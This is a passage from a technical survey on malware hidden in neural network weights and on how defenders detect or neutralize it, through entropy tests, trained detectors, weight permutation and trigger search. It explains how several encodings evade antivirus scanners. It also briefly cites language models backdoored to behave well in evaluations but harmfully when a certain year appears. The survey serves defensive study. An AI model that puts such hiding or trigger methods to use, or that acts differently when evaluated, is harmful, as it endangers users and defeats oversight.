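An analyst who recovers an encrypted payload from a model can measure its size and see which features of the machine or input the extractor uses to make the key. If those features have few possible values, the analyst can guess the key. Otherwise, the payload may stay unreadable until someone captures it on the intended machine. Sharif and colleagues suggest that defenders record a suspicious program's network traffic and other interactions with its environment, because the record may contain the value needed to make the key.

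But the extractor remains visible, so a user can reject the model without knowing whom the payload targeted or what it would have done.

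## Finding a payload in a stored model

A defender who has the extractor can recognise an attack from its code. If the extractor is in separate software, the defender may have only a file of weights and must judge from the numbers whether they contain hidden data.

### Searching for known malware

Antivirus programs recognise much malware by its signature, a sequence of bytes that occurs in a known malicious program and rarely anywhere else. Storing the program in a model's weights breaks up this sequence. If an attacker replaces the last two bytes of each 32-bit weight, a 16-byte signature is spread over eight weights, in two-byte pieces separated by two bytes of ordinary data. If the attacker replaces one bit per weight, the signature is spread over 128 weights and none of its bytes stays whole.

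In early tests, antivirus engines mostly missed malware hidden in a model's weights. In 2020, Liu and colleagues tried 37 engines on malware samples. Between 62% and 92% of the engines detected the bare samples, but at most one (2.7%) did so once the samples were in a model's weights. Wang and colleagues submitted EvilModel files to 58 engines, and none flagged them.

Hitaj and colleagues nevertheless write that traditional antivirus software can detect these earlier encodings. This may be true of some versions. StegoNet's resilience training overwrites whole weights, so if the chosen weights are next to each other, the malware's bytes stay together and a signature can match them.

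A scanner could also undo the simplest encodings before searching. If a payload fills the same number of fraction bits in every weight, starting from the first, the scanner has only 23 possibilities to try in a 32-bit file. An attacker can defeat this search by encrypting the payload or choosing a less obvious encoding. A scanner would have to repeat the extractor's whole procedure to read a PermaNet payload, and Wood and Stringer know of no general-purpose scanner that could.

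### Measuring randomness

An inspector who can't recognise the payload might still notice that some bits are less random than they should be. The usual measure is entropy. If pᵢ is the share of bytes that have the value i, the entropy is

H = −(p₀ log₂ p₀ + p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p₂₅₅ log₂ p₂₅₅)

It is 8 bits per byte when all 256 values are equally common and zero when every byte is the same.

The last bytes of clean 32-bit weights are close to random, so their entropy is near 8 bits per byte. The entropy of malware varies. *GrayShield* used a 134 KB script at about 4.8 bits per byte and a 9 MB compiled program at about 7.95. The script would stand out among the last bytes of a model's weights, but the program would be much harder to notice. Encrypting either one would bring its entropy to almost exactly 8.

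Measuring the entropy of the whole file could miss even the script. If the script were stored in the last bytes of ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights, it would replace only 0.5% of those bytes and lower their overall entropy by less than a thousandth of a bit. The inspector would have to measure short stretches separately. In a stretch of 4,096 weights that the script filled completely, the entropy of the last bytes would drop obviously, to about 4.8 bits.

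Other tests examine the values of the weights instead of their bits. If an attacker uses spread-spectrum encoding to add a signal of ±0.001 to weights with a typical size of 0.01, the typical size rises to √(0.01² + 0.001²), or about 0.01005. A defender who doesn't know the original size would learn little from this 0.5% increase. Hitaj and colleagues claim that statistical analysis of the weights doesn't reveal their payload even to a defender who knows how the encoding works. Such a defender would still lack the random patterns needed to add up the signal.

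*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with GradLock, an attack that leaks private data. The study compared altered and normal models using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference, D, between two models in the share of weights below any given value. D was 0.035, 0.043 and 0.158 on three image datasets. The paper describes these values as low and reports that most changes in the weights' statistics were no larger than the differences between ordinary training runs. But a D of 0.158 is a difference of almost 16 percentage points, so the test might work on models whose clean versions vary less.

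### Methods developed for pictures

Most steganalysis was developed for pictures, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. A detector can therefore predict each pixel from those around it and look for unusual errors. *Stego Battlefield* (2026) compared eight such detectors. On one set of photographs with other pictures hidden inside them, a classical method had an average F1 score of about 0.80, and the two best neural networks scored more than 0.99.

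Classic steganalysis did little better than chance at detecting the models that Wang and colleagues had altered. Neighbouring weights do not resemble each other as neighbouring pixels do, so a detector has little information for predicting a weight's last bits. Those bits also look random in unaltered models.

### Cachin's definition of security

The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a definition in 2000 that helps to explain when any of these tests can work. Let P(x) be the probability that a clean object has the form x, and Q(x) the probability that an object with hidden data has that form. The distance between the two distributions is

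D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible forms. (This D has nothing to do with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.) An encoding is perfectly secure if the distance is zero and ε-secure if it is at most ε. At zero, clean and altered objects follow the same distribution, so any test raises alarms equally often on both.

For example, suppose the last bit of a clean weight is 1 half the time, but the bits of an unencrypted payload are 1 only 40% of the time. The distance for one bit is

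0.5 log₂(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.6) ≈ 0.029

One bit is almost useless as evidence, but the distances for independent bits add up. For 10,000 bits, the total is about 294, and the inspector can detect the payload by counting the ones. A clean model would have about 5,000, rarely more than 100 above or below, while the payload would have about 4,000. If the attacker encrypts the payload so that half its bits are 1, the distance falls to zero and counting no longer helps.

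In practice, nobody knows the exact distribution of clean weights, because it depends on the architecture, the training data and the training method. A detector has to estimate it from examples.

### Detectors trained on weights

*Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks* (2023) describes its detectors as the first for payloads in the low-order bits of neural networks. Gilkarov and Dubin used four collections of small image classifiers, one for each of four image datasets. They copied each network and filled the last X bits of every weight in the copy with malware, repeating or truncating it to fit. X ranged from 1 to 23, the number of bits in each weight's fraction.

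They tried three kinds of input for the detectors. The first was the weights themselves. The second was the network's gradients, which are the changes that training on a blank picture would make to the weights. The third came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. They trained the autoencoder on networks from the same collection and expected it to rebuild altered networks less accurately.

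The raw weights gave the best results. The table shows how a classifier made of many small decision trees performed with them. The first figure in each cell is the share of altered networks it detected, and the second is the share of clean networks it wrongly flagged. Both are calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and recall.

| Bits overwritten | CIFAR10 | MNIST | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
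| 20 or more | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| 19 | 100% / 2% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 1% |
| 18 | 89% / 17% | 100% / 0% | 99% / 5% | 95% / 11% |
| 17 | 51% / 51% | 96% / 11% | 76% / 24% | 42% / 63% |
| 16 | 25% / 77% | 51% / 57% | 44% / 56% | 15% / 83% |

Detection drops sharply at about the point where the payload no longer changes the weights' values noticeably. The classifier received only those values, and overwriting 16 bits changes a weight by less than 1%.

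The results below 50% are worse than random guessing. With few bits overwritten, another of the classifiers was right only about 10% of the time. The likely cause is that every clean network had an almost identical altered twin, and the classifier had apparently learned to recognise individual networks instead of payloads. If one twin was in the training data, the classifier gave its label to the other twin in the test data, which was wrong. Gilkarov and Dubin used 80% of the networks for training, so if they split the data at random, about 80% of the test networks would have had a twin there. Getting those wrong and guessing on the other 20% gives an overall accuracy of about 10%, which matches the result.

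Another detector learned only from clean networks and flagged any network that its autoencoder rebuilt unusually badly. It does not depend on a particular encoding, but it did better than guessing only when the payload filled at least 21 bits of each weight, and on one collection of networks only when the payload filled all 23.

These tests are also far from a realistic attack. The networks had about 2,000 weights each, so at 18 bits per weight, each could hold only 4.5 KB, less than the smallest malware sample in *EvilModel 2.0*. In a large network, a payload might change only a small share of the weights. Gilkarov and Dubin acknowledge that their attack altered every layer and that payloads confined to one part of a network could be harder to detect.

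### Turning weights into pictures

*Model X-Ray* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2024) changed the detector's input to an image of the model's weights. The software splits each 32-bit weight into its four bytes and uses each byte as the brightness of a pixel, from 0 to 255. The first bytes of all the weights form one picture, the second bytes another, and so on. The software places the four pictures side by side and resizes the combined image to a fixed size. The last byte therefore takes up as much of the input as the first, although it has much less effect on the weight's value.

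A neural network converts the image into a short list of numbers. Training moves the lists for clean models closer together and away from those for altered models. The detector then gives a new model the label of the group whose average is nearer or, in another version, the label of the single nearest example. This is few-shot learning, or learning from very few examples. The detector needed only three clean models and three altered copies, whereas the 2023 method used about 40,000.

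On one of the earlier collections of small networks, the detector's accuracy was between 85% and 100% with 8 to 18 bits overwritten. Gilkarov and Dubin then trained it on three well-known image classifiers and tested it on five with different architectures, all with fewer than 10 million weights. The best version made no mistakes with six or more bits overwritten. The best mean accuracy was about 80% with five bits, 70% with four and 60% with three. On 14 larger networks carrying different malware, accuracy was at least 70% with six or more bits overwritten and 100% with 16 or more.

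This is good evidence that a detector can recognise low-order-bit payloads in architectures it has not seen before, but weak evidence about false alarms, because the tests included only five clean models in one case and 14 in the other. With no false alarms among five clean models, the true rate could still be as high as 45%; with none among 14, it could be as high as 19%. Gilkarov and Dubin trained the detector 50 times from different random starting points, but tested it on the same models each time.

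An inspector also doesn't know how many bits an attacker has overwritten. The results above come from detectors trained and tested on the same number of overwritten bits. When Gilkarov and Dubin tested single detectors on every number of bits, the best average score was about 85%. Clean models count for half of this score, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 30%.

It is also unclear what the detector recognises. The payloads were ordinary malware samples, and compiled programs often contain long runs of zeros, which would make the picture of the last bytes darker than random bytes would, even after resizing. If the detector relies on this difference, encrypting the payload would remove it.

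Gilkarov and Dubin tested whether the method works on other encodings, using 13 models with spread-spectrum payloads and three clean ones. They selected detectors that had done well on this test, and the best reached about 80% accuracy. They conclude that some detectors can recognise this very different encoding, but the accuracy figure doesn't support that, because a detector that flagged every model would have been right in 13 of 16 cases, or 81%.

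All of these experiments used 32-bit image classifiers. Gilkarov and Dubin leave 16-bit and more heavily compressed formats, which are common in language models, to future work. *GrayShield*, published two years later, still cites *Model X-Ray* as its example of a detector.

### Recognising a chosen row order

PermaNet leaves the individual weights unchanged, so only the order of the rows and columns can reveal a payload, not entropy or the distribution of values. Wood and Stringer know of no reason why training would favour one order, so they assume that all n! orders of n rows are equally likely in a clean model. They use Cachin's definition to work out what an inspector can learn.

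An inspector who knows the attacker's sorting rule can read the payload as the extractor does. If the result is a recognisable program, the inspector has found it. If the attacker has made the payload look random, the row orders still give a smaller clue. Three rows have six possible orders, numbered 0 to 5, but the two bits they can store cover only 0 to 3. Orders 4 and 5 therefore never carry a payload, although a third of clean matrices have one of them. Wood and Stringer call this the support gap. In Cachin's formula, Q(x) is zero for these two orders while P(x) is 1/6, so the distance is infinite.

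An infinite distance lets an inspector clear a matrix with certainty only if its row order falls in the gap. An order outside the gap could be clean or altered. With 26 rows, 23% of clean orders fall in the gap, and the share is always below half. Mistral 7B has 33 orders that an attacker can choose separately, so the chance that a clean copy has all of them in the gap is less than one in eight billion. Wood and Stringer suggest that a defender could accept only models whose orders all fall in the gap, but publishers would have to reorder nearly every clean model first.

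The gap disappears if the attacker's sorting rule depends on a secret key. Every order is equally likely to an inspector without the key, and Wood and Stringer conclude that the encoding is perfectly secure. Their conclusion applies only when the inspector has just the weights. The extractor also needs the key, so if the key comes with the model, an inspector can use it to recover the payload.

Wood and Stringer mention a test that doesn't require knowing the rule. A model probably performs best with its rows in their original order, so an inspector could shuffle them many times and check whether the delivered order performs better than most of the shuffles. If it doesn't, someone may have reordered the rows. Wood and Stringer did not investigate whether this works. The differences in performance would be small, and an honest publisher might also have reordered the rows.

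### Comparing a model with a trusted original

Detection is easy if the inspector has a trusted copy of the same model. Comparing the weights one by one reveals any payload that changed or moved them, whatever the encoding. Wood and Stringer exclude this case from their analysis because the comparison would immediately expose a reordered model.

The comparison has to be exact. *GrayShield* hid malware in four 32-bit models for text and images and measured how far the weights moved. The distance was negligible when up to 16 of each weight's 32 bits were overwritten, but grew quickly beyond that. An inspector who ignored small differences would miss payloads up to half the size of the weights.

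Harmless changes can also make two files differ. Converting a model from pickle to safetensors changes the file but not the weights, so the inspector should compare the weights instead of the files. If the publisher has rounded the weights to a smaller format, the inspector can round the original in the same way and compare the results, provided the publisher states which software and settings to use.

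Models that the publisher presents as fine-tuned are harder to check, because training can change every weight. The original model still helps if the publisher claims to have trained only some layers, since the others should match exactly. It should also help against PermaNet, because fine-tuning usually changes rows slightly without reordering them. An inspector could match each row to the most similar one in the original and see whether the order has changed. This check would miss a payload in the low-order bits of retrained weights.

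A new model has no earlier copy for comparison, but the inspector can check whether the file fits its description. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a malicious upload to Hugging Face that appeared to be a Qwen2 language model with about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 KB. People downloaded the model 108 times in three days, and none of the platform's scanners flagged it. A size check would have caught this attack, but it can't catch a payload hidden in existing weights, because the file stays the same size.

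### False alarms in a large repository

A detector that works well in a laboratory can still be impractical for checking a public repository. Suppose one model in 100,000 carries a payload, and a detector always finds it but also flags 1% of clean models. Checking 100,000 models would produce one true alarm and about 1,000 false ones.

In general, if a share π of models carry payloads, the detector finds a share d of them, and it flags a share f of clean models, the probability that a flagged model really carries a payload is

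πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

In the example, about 0.1% of alarms are real. The detector already finds every payload, so finding more can't raise this share. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 clean models. To show with 95% confidence that a detector has a rate this low, researchers would need to test it on about 300,000 clean models without a false alarm.

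Published detectors fall far short of this standard. Westphal and colleagues allowed their probes for leaked secrets a 5% false-alarm rate, which would produce 5,000 false alarms in the same repository. One scanner tested in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* flagged every file with the same confidence, including a harmless PyTorch model. Its detection rate would be perfect, but its results would be useless for telling malicious files from harmless ones.

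One bad model in 100,000 may be too high an estimate for payloads in weights, because real attacks have typically kept their payloads outside the weights. The same study confirmed 41 malicious models on Hugging Face and found none on ModelScope or Kaggle.

The same detector is much more useful for a model that is already under suspicion. Suppose an analyst finds a script that turns weights into bytes and, after considering innocent explanations, estimates a 50% chance that the model carries a payload. If a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate then flags the model, that chance rises to about 99%.

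## Destroying a payload without finding it

A defender who can't tell which models carry payloads can alter all of them, which is called neutralization. This avoids false alarms, because changing a clean model does no harm if the model still works. The defender also doesn't need a decryption key, since an encrypted payload is as easy to damage as a plain one.

Neutralization works because a vast number of slightly different weights would give the user good answers, while the extractor needs particular bits in particular places. Suppose a change to the weights flips one payload bit in 10,000. A 100 KB program has 800,000 bits, so about 80 would be wrong, and without error correction the program would probably fail. If the flipped bits were low-order bits of the weights, the user would notice no change in the model's answers.

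### Fine-tuning, pruning and lower precision

Many users already fine-tune, prune or quantize the models they download. The table shows the likely effect of each change on the published encodings.

| Encoding | Fine-tuning all layers | Pruning weights | Rounding to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits | Destroys it | Destroys it if payload weights become zero | Destroys it |
| Value-mapping | Destroys it | Destroys it if payload weights become zero | Destroys it |
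| Sign-mapping | Usually leaves it intact | Destroys it if payload weights become zero | Probably leaves most of it intact |
| Spread-spectrum | Usually leaves it intact | Leaves it intact unless very heavy | Uncertain |
| Row order | Untested | Destroys it | Destroys it |

The spread-spectrum encoding MaleficNet 2.0 is the hardest to remove by these means. During fine-tuning, Hitaj and colleagues measured the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of the payload's signal with that of the original weights. The extractor can recover the payload if the ratio is above 0 decibels. In the image classifier VGG-11, the ratio dropped a little at first and then settled at about 7.5 decibels, which means the signal had more than five times the power of the noise. Training makes its largest changes early, so continuing for longer did little further damage. They saw the same pattern when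 they retrained another classifier three times in a row.

Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) got mostly the same result in an independent test, reported in *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry*. They hid MaleficNet payloads of up to 10 KB in five sizes of the image classifier ResNet, then retrained each network for four lengths of time. The payload survived in 19 of the 20 cases. The exception was ResNet-50 after 50 passes through the training data.

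Pruning half the weights left every payload intact. Pruning three quarters corrupted the payloads in the three largest networks, but those networks also lost 21% to 24% of their original accuracy. In the smallest network, the payload survived the removal of 95% of the weights, by which point the classifier was useless. However, the payloads were small, as in the tests by Hitaj and colleagues.

Hitaj and colleagues claim that quantizing a carrier destroys the payload, but they report no test of this. In *NeuPerm*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2025) report results that cast some doubt on the claim. They added random noise to MaleficNet carriers, and only noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 removed the payload. That much noise also reduced the image classifiers' accuracy to chance.

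Rounding acts much like noise, but on a smaller scale. If a layer's weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the values in an 8-bit format are about 0.0008 apart, so rounding moves a typical weight by only 0.0002. The payload might survive this if the extractor can read the new format.

Other hidden data can survive even coarser rounding. *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (2026) describes a way to smuggle medical images out in a network's weights. The recovered images lost quality gradually when the researchers fine-tuned, pruned or quantized the network, even to 4 bits per weight. This is only indirect evidence about malware, because small errors that leave a scan usable would usually break a program, but it suggests that low precision isn't guaranteed to destroy a payload.

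### Overwriting the low-order bits

A more direct method is to replace the bits that a payload might occupy. *GrayShield* does this to the last 19 of the 23 fraction bits in each 32-bit weight. In tests on four models, the extractor recovered practically every payload bit correctly before the replacement and about half of them afterwards, which is no better than guessing.

The defender does best when half of the payload's bits come out wrong. If every bit were wrong, the attacker could recover the payload by flipping them all.

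A short proof shows that if the defender replaces every bit the extractor reads, and chooses the new bits independently of the payload, the extractor recovers only the defender's pattern. That pattern would be the same for any payload, so an error-correcting code can't restore the original. In tests, recovery was no better than guessing, even when the attacker had repeated the payload three or five times or protected it with a standard error-correcting code.

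This proof doesn't depend on the particular pattern. GrayShield uses one based on Gray codes, in which neighbouring binary numbers differ by a single bit, because in tests it disturbed the distribution of the weights less than the alternatives did. Rounding the weights to 8 bits was about as effective at removing the payload. Random noise was unreliable, and the extractor still got 69% of the bits right on average.

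Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But each test used only 512 examples, so one changed answer moved the score by 0.2 points. The tests therefore could not measure small losses precisely.

The proof covers only the bits that the defender overwrites. By default, GrayShield skips the token embeddings (the table that turns each token into numbers) and the output layer, so a payload there would survive. The method also leaves every weight's sign unchanged, so it doesn't affect a payload stored by sign-mapping. A spread-spectrum signal would probably survive too. Overwriting 19 fraction bits changes a weight by at most about 6%, or 0.0006 for a weight of 0.01, which is small compared with the noise that MaleficNet withstood.

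### Reordering the units

All the published encodings depend on the positions of the weights. An extractor looks for low-order bits in a certain sequence, signs at listed places, or weights that line up with a random pattern. A defender can therefore defeat them by moving the weights, and can do this without changing what the model computes by using the same symmetry that PermaNet uses to store a payload.

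Take two successive layers with weights W₁ and W₂. If P shuffles the units between them and Pᵀ reverses the shuffle, then

(W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP f(W₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x)

The output is the same, but the file now contains PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ instead of W₁ and W₂. An extractor that tries to read the first row of W₁ gets a row that used to be in a different position.

Shuffling damages a spread-spectrum payload just as severely. In the earlier example with 10,000 weights, the payload bit contributed 10 to the extractor's sum and the original weights contributed about 1. After shuffling, the weights no longer line up with the pattern, so about half the payload's contributions count with the wrong sign. They mostly cancel, leaving about 0.1, which is too small to detect against the contribution from the original weights. Error correction can't recover a signal this weak.

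Two groups published defences of this kind in autumn 2025. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues shuffle each layer and add a step that restores the order of its output whenever the model runs. This destroyed the payload in all five networks without reducing accuracy, but the networks took 26% to 48% longer to run.

NeuPerm avoids the delay by writing the reverse shuffle into the next layer's weights, as in the equation. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues had considered this method and thought it less safe, because an attacker could write an extractor that tries several orders. That is a realistic worry only when a layer has few possible orders, and a layer of 14,336 units, as in Mistral 7B, has about 2¹⁷⁷²⁶⁷.

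Gilkarov and Dubin tested NeuPerm on MaleficNet carriers. In four image classifiers, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from between 1 and 8 decibels to between −9 and −56, far below what extraction requires. Accuracy did not change in three classifiers and fell by 0.002 percentage points in the fourth. The language model Llama 3.2 1B's score on a reading test fell from 18.1 to 18.0, a smaller difference than the variation between repeated runs.

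NeuPerm scrambled the payload less in the language model, where the ratio fell from about 7 decibels to between −0.9 and −2.1, only just below the threshold. Part of the signal may have survived in the weights that NeuPerm didn't move. It reordered 889 million of the model's 1.5 billion weights, or about 60%. An attacker could store about 76 MB in the rest by hiding one bit in each. Gilkarov and Dubin acknowledge that a payload confined to such weights would survive.

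Companies also face a legal obstacle, because danigil's *NeuPerm* repository on GitHub describes the method as patent-pending and licenses the code only for non-commercial use without modification.

### Moving every weight in a language model

Wood and Stringer closed this gap in September 2026 by also shuffling x, the list of numbers that represents each token. Each layer computes a result from this list and adds it back to the list.

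If the defender shuffles the token embeddings, the list enters the model as Px instead of x. A matrix W that reads the list then becomes WPᵀ, and since WPᵀPx = Wx, the layer receives the same values as before. A matrix V that writes to the list becomes PV, so its result arrives in the shuffled order and the addition still works:

Px + PVz = P(x + Vz)

Here z is what the layer has computed. The list stays in the shuffled order between layers, until the final matrix is applied with another Pᵀ and produces the normal output. Between these steps, the model rescales the list by its overall size, which doesn't depend on order, and multiplies each entry by a stored factor. The defender shuffles these factors in the same way. The same shuffle therefore affects every weight matrix in the model.

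Wood and Stringer compared this method with NeuPerm on TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. They hid a small MaleficNet payload in one matrix at a time and ran 100 trials for each location. The table shows how often each defence made the payload unrecoverable.

| Location of the payload | NeuPerm | Wood and Stringer's method |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 0% | 100% |
| Feed-forward layers | 100% | 100% |
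| Attention | 77% | 100% |

NeuPerm failed in the embeddings because it doesn't move them. It partly failed in attention, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another, because TinyLlama divides each layer's attention calculation into four groups and NeuPerm can only rearrange whole groups. Four groups have 24 possible orders, and a random order often leaves some groups where they were.

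| Groups left in place | Number of orders |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| One | 8 |
| Two | 6 |
| All four | 1 |

The MaleficNet payload has enough redundancy to survive if at least two of the four groups stay in place, which happens in 7 of the 24 possible orders, or 29%. NeuPerm should therefore succeed about 71% of the time, and 77 successes in 100 trials is within chance variation of that rate.

A payload stored in low-order bits has no redundancy, but a small one can fit inside the first group. It survives whenever that group stays in place, which happens in 6 of the 24 orders. NeuPerm removed the small payload in 77% of trials. A larger payload that spans all four groups survives only if no group moves, and NeuPerm removed it in 98% of trials.

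These results expose a weakness in the argument that Gilkarov and Dubin gave for their method. They calculated that if each of 1,000 payload bits had a 99% chance of staying in place, the chance that all of them would stay was 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The calculation assumes that the bits move independently, but all the weights in a group move together, so 1,000 bits inside one of four groups survive a quarter of the time. Larger models are only somewhat safer. Llama 3.3 70B has eight groups per layer, so a small payload in the first group would survive NeuPerm one time in eight.

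Wood and Stringer's method shuffles single positions in the token's list, which has 2,048 positions in TinyLlama. A random shuffle leaves one item in place on average, however long the list is, so a very small payload could stay in place by chance. They therefore use only derangements, orders in which every item moves. For the items A, B, C and D, the order B, A, D, C is a derangement, but A, C, D, B is not because A stays first. The software draws random orders until it finds a derangement. About 37% of random orders are derangements, so this takes fewer than three attempts on average.

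Shuffling the token's list removes the older encodings but not PermaNet. PermaNet stores most of its payload in the order of the feed-forward units, so the defender has to shuffle those units as well. Wood and Stringer shuffled both in the copy of Mistral 7B that carried their test picture, and the extractor could no longer recover the picture.

### The cost in changed predictions

A defender's shuffle changes the model's output slightly through rounding, as an attacker's does. Wood and Stringer compared the largest change from five random shuffles with the changes caused by three common quantized formats. The distance in the table measures how much the models' full sets of next-token probabilities differ, with zero meaning they are identical.

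| Change to the model | TinyLlama: same top choice | TinyLlama: distance | Mistral 7B: same top choice | Mistral 7B: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 98.7% | 0.0006 | 98.6% | 0.0019 |
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 97.6% | 0.0021 | 98.4% | 0.0010 |
| Q6_K (6-bit) | 94.6% | 0.0213 | 95.1% | 0.1028 |
| LLM.int8() (8-bit) | 93.2% | 0.0163 | 94.9% | 0.0094 |

Reordering changed TinyLlama's predictions less than any of the quantized formats did. Its effect on Mistral 7B was comparable to that of Q8_0, the mildest format. GPT-OSS 20B's predictions changed more, with the top choice staying the same at 97.1% of positions, but Wood and Stringer did not compare the reordered model with quantized copies.

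The drift doesn't seem to build up with repeated shuffling. The Mistral carrier's distance from the original was 0.0019 before neutralization and 0.0016 afterwards. A defender can reduce the drift by running the model in a more precise number format.

Reordering may cause problems for honest publishers who watermark their weights to prove ownership. *Find the Lady* (2023) points out that these watermarks often rely on the weights staying in their original positions.

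### What neutralization cannot remove

*Find the Lady* presents a remedy for watermarks that puts shuffled units back in their original order. An extractor that could do the same might recover a payload after reordering, so Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues warn that their defence may not be future-proof. They also expect that attackers could design encodings that don't depend on order, though these would have much less capacity.

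A defender can guard against an extractor that restores the order of the units by also overwriting the low-order bits, so that they contain only the defender's pattern. For PermaNet, restoring the original order doesn't help the attacker, because the payload was encoded in the order that the defender replaced.

Neutralization also has to happen before any code in the model package can run. If an extractor in a pickle file acts while the model loads, shuffling the weights after loading is too late. Wood and Stringer suggest reading the weights in a sandbox or separating them from the rest of the package first. The defender also needs software that accounts for the model's architecture, because a shuffle that misses one matrix would ruin the model.

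Neutralization leaves the extractor and trigger in the package, though it would disable some triggers by accident. For example, the face trigger that Wang and colleagues built compares 128 units with a stored pattern, and reordering those units would disrupt the comparison. But reordering preserves the classifier's output, so a trigger that reads the final scores would still fire, and behavioural backdoors would still work.

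If the trigger fires after the weights have been reordered, the extractor recovers meaningless bytes instead of the payload. Reordering does not disable other harmful instructions in the extractor or a payload stored outside the weights. It would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack of May 2026, in which a script downloaded the malware from the internet.

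## Looking for a trigger before deployment

Neutralization leaves the extractor in place, so a user may still want to know whether a downloaded model package contains one and what would trigger it. Running the model on many inputs in an isolated environment and observing its behavior seldom reveals a rare trigger.

### What random testing can show

Suppose a trigger fires on a share p of inputs, and a tester tries N inputs drawn at random. The probability that none of them sets it off is

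(1 − p)^N

If the trigger fires on one input in a million, 10,000 tests miss it 99% of the time.

| Share of inputs that fire the trigger | Chance that 10,000 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 3 billion |

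A tester who has seen no activations can use the same formula to estimate an upper limit on how often the trigger fires. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/N. After 10,000 tests without an activation, the tester can be 95% confident that the trigger fires on fewer than 0.03% of inputs. But a camera that takes a picture every three seconds takes 28,800 a day, so a trigger just below this limit could fire eight or nine times a day.

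More computing power makes it practical to test more inputs. A classifier that processes 1,000 pictures a second gets through three million in 50 minutes. The bigger problem is that the 3/N limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Testing a classifier on a million photographs of cats and dogs doesn't show how it responds to a chessboard, and the attacker can decide when to hold one in front of the camera. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on typical applications, but random spot-checks will miss wrong decisions on rare ones.

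Environmental triggers are even harder to set off by chance. Processing ten thousand pictures in one afternoon tests only one date. The Michelangelo virus, for example, did its damage only on 6 March. Behavioural backdoors can use dates too. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier work on language models that behaved well in evaluations but behaved harmfully when their instructions mentioned a certain year.

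Testing every possible input would show whether a model has a trigger, but this is feasible only for tiny models. In *PoTrojan* (2018), Zou, Shi and colleagues trained a network to convert four binary digits into a number from 0 to 15, then added one unit that fired only when all four digits were 1. For that input, the output dropped from 14.9 to 13.9. Trying all 16 possible inputs would reveal the fault. An image classifier with 154,587 input values, each with 256 possible levels, has about 10³⁷²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

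### Forcing the program down each branch

An analyst who has the extractor's code can search it for the trigger condition. A trigger is usually a branch, where the program compares two values and continues in one of two ways. *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, by Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, describes a tool called MineSweeper that finds such branches and works out what would make the program take each one.

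One of their examples is a worm that attacks a website at 10:06 on 9 November. If an analyst set the clock to random minutes of the year, 10,000 attempts would miss the attack 98% of the time. MineSweeper instead treats the date and time as unknowns, like x in an equation, and records every comparison that involves them. The worm first checks whether the day is 9. MineSweeper follows both possibilities, and on the path where the day is 9, it reaches a check of the hour, then the month, then the minute. At the end of this path it has the formula

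day = 9 and hour = 10 and month = 11 and minute = 6

A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a formula, finds the answer immediately. MineSweeper then runs the worm in a controlled environment set to this date and time, so the analyst can watch the attack.

The method is practical because few instructions in a program depend on the trigger. In four tests with existing software, at most one instruction in about 20,000 depended on it, and the computer could run the rest normally.

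| Program | Trigger | Branches that depended on it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom, an email worm | Date | 11 | 28 minutes |
| NetSky, an email worm | Date and hour | 6 | 9 minutes |
| Perfect Keylogger | Word in a window title | 2 | 2 minutes |
| TFN, a tool for flooding websites | Network command | 14 | 21 minutes |

In MyDoom, the tool found two attack dates and the date on which the worm stopped spreading. Brumley and colleagues confirmed that it had found all the known triggers in the two worms and the keylogger. This is good evidence that the method works on ordinary malware, but four programs are a small sample, and their writers had not designed them to resist this kind of analysis. The tool also needed manual help with the keylogger. It examined the window title one letter at a time and progressed very slowly until the researchers gave it a short description of the text-search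 function.

No tool can find every trigger in every program. Brumley and colleagues point out that a perfect trigger detector could also tell whether any program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible. In practice, the solver sometimes runs out of time or memory, so a search that finds nothing does not prove the program has no trigger.

The tests did not involve neural networks, but the method should transfer to an extractor if the analyst treats the classifier's scores as the unknowns. Working backwards from the scores to the pixels of a picture would require the solver to handle millions of multiplications. MineSweeper lets the user choose any library call as a source of unknown values and can replace the result of that call when it runs the program. For a rank trigger, the solver would only have to produce a few numbers in the right order. The extractor would then act as if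 it had seen the chessboard, although the analyst would not know that a chessboard was the trigger.

A hash comparison is harder, because the solver can't work backwards from a hash to the value that produced it. Brumley and colleagues suggest that the tool could follow the branch anyway, without knowing what would activate it. This works if the code behind the branch is readable. If the payload is encrypted with a key derived from the trigger, the analyst learns that a hidden branch exists, but not what it does.

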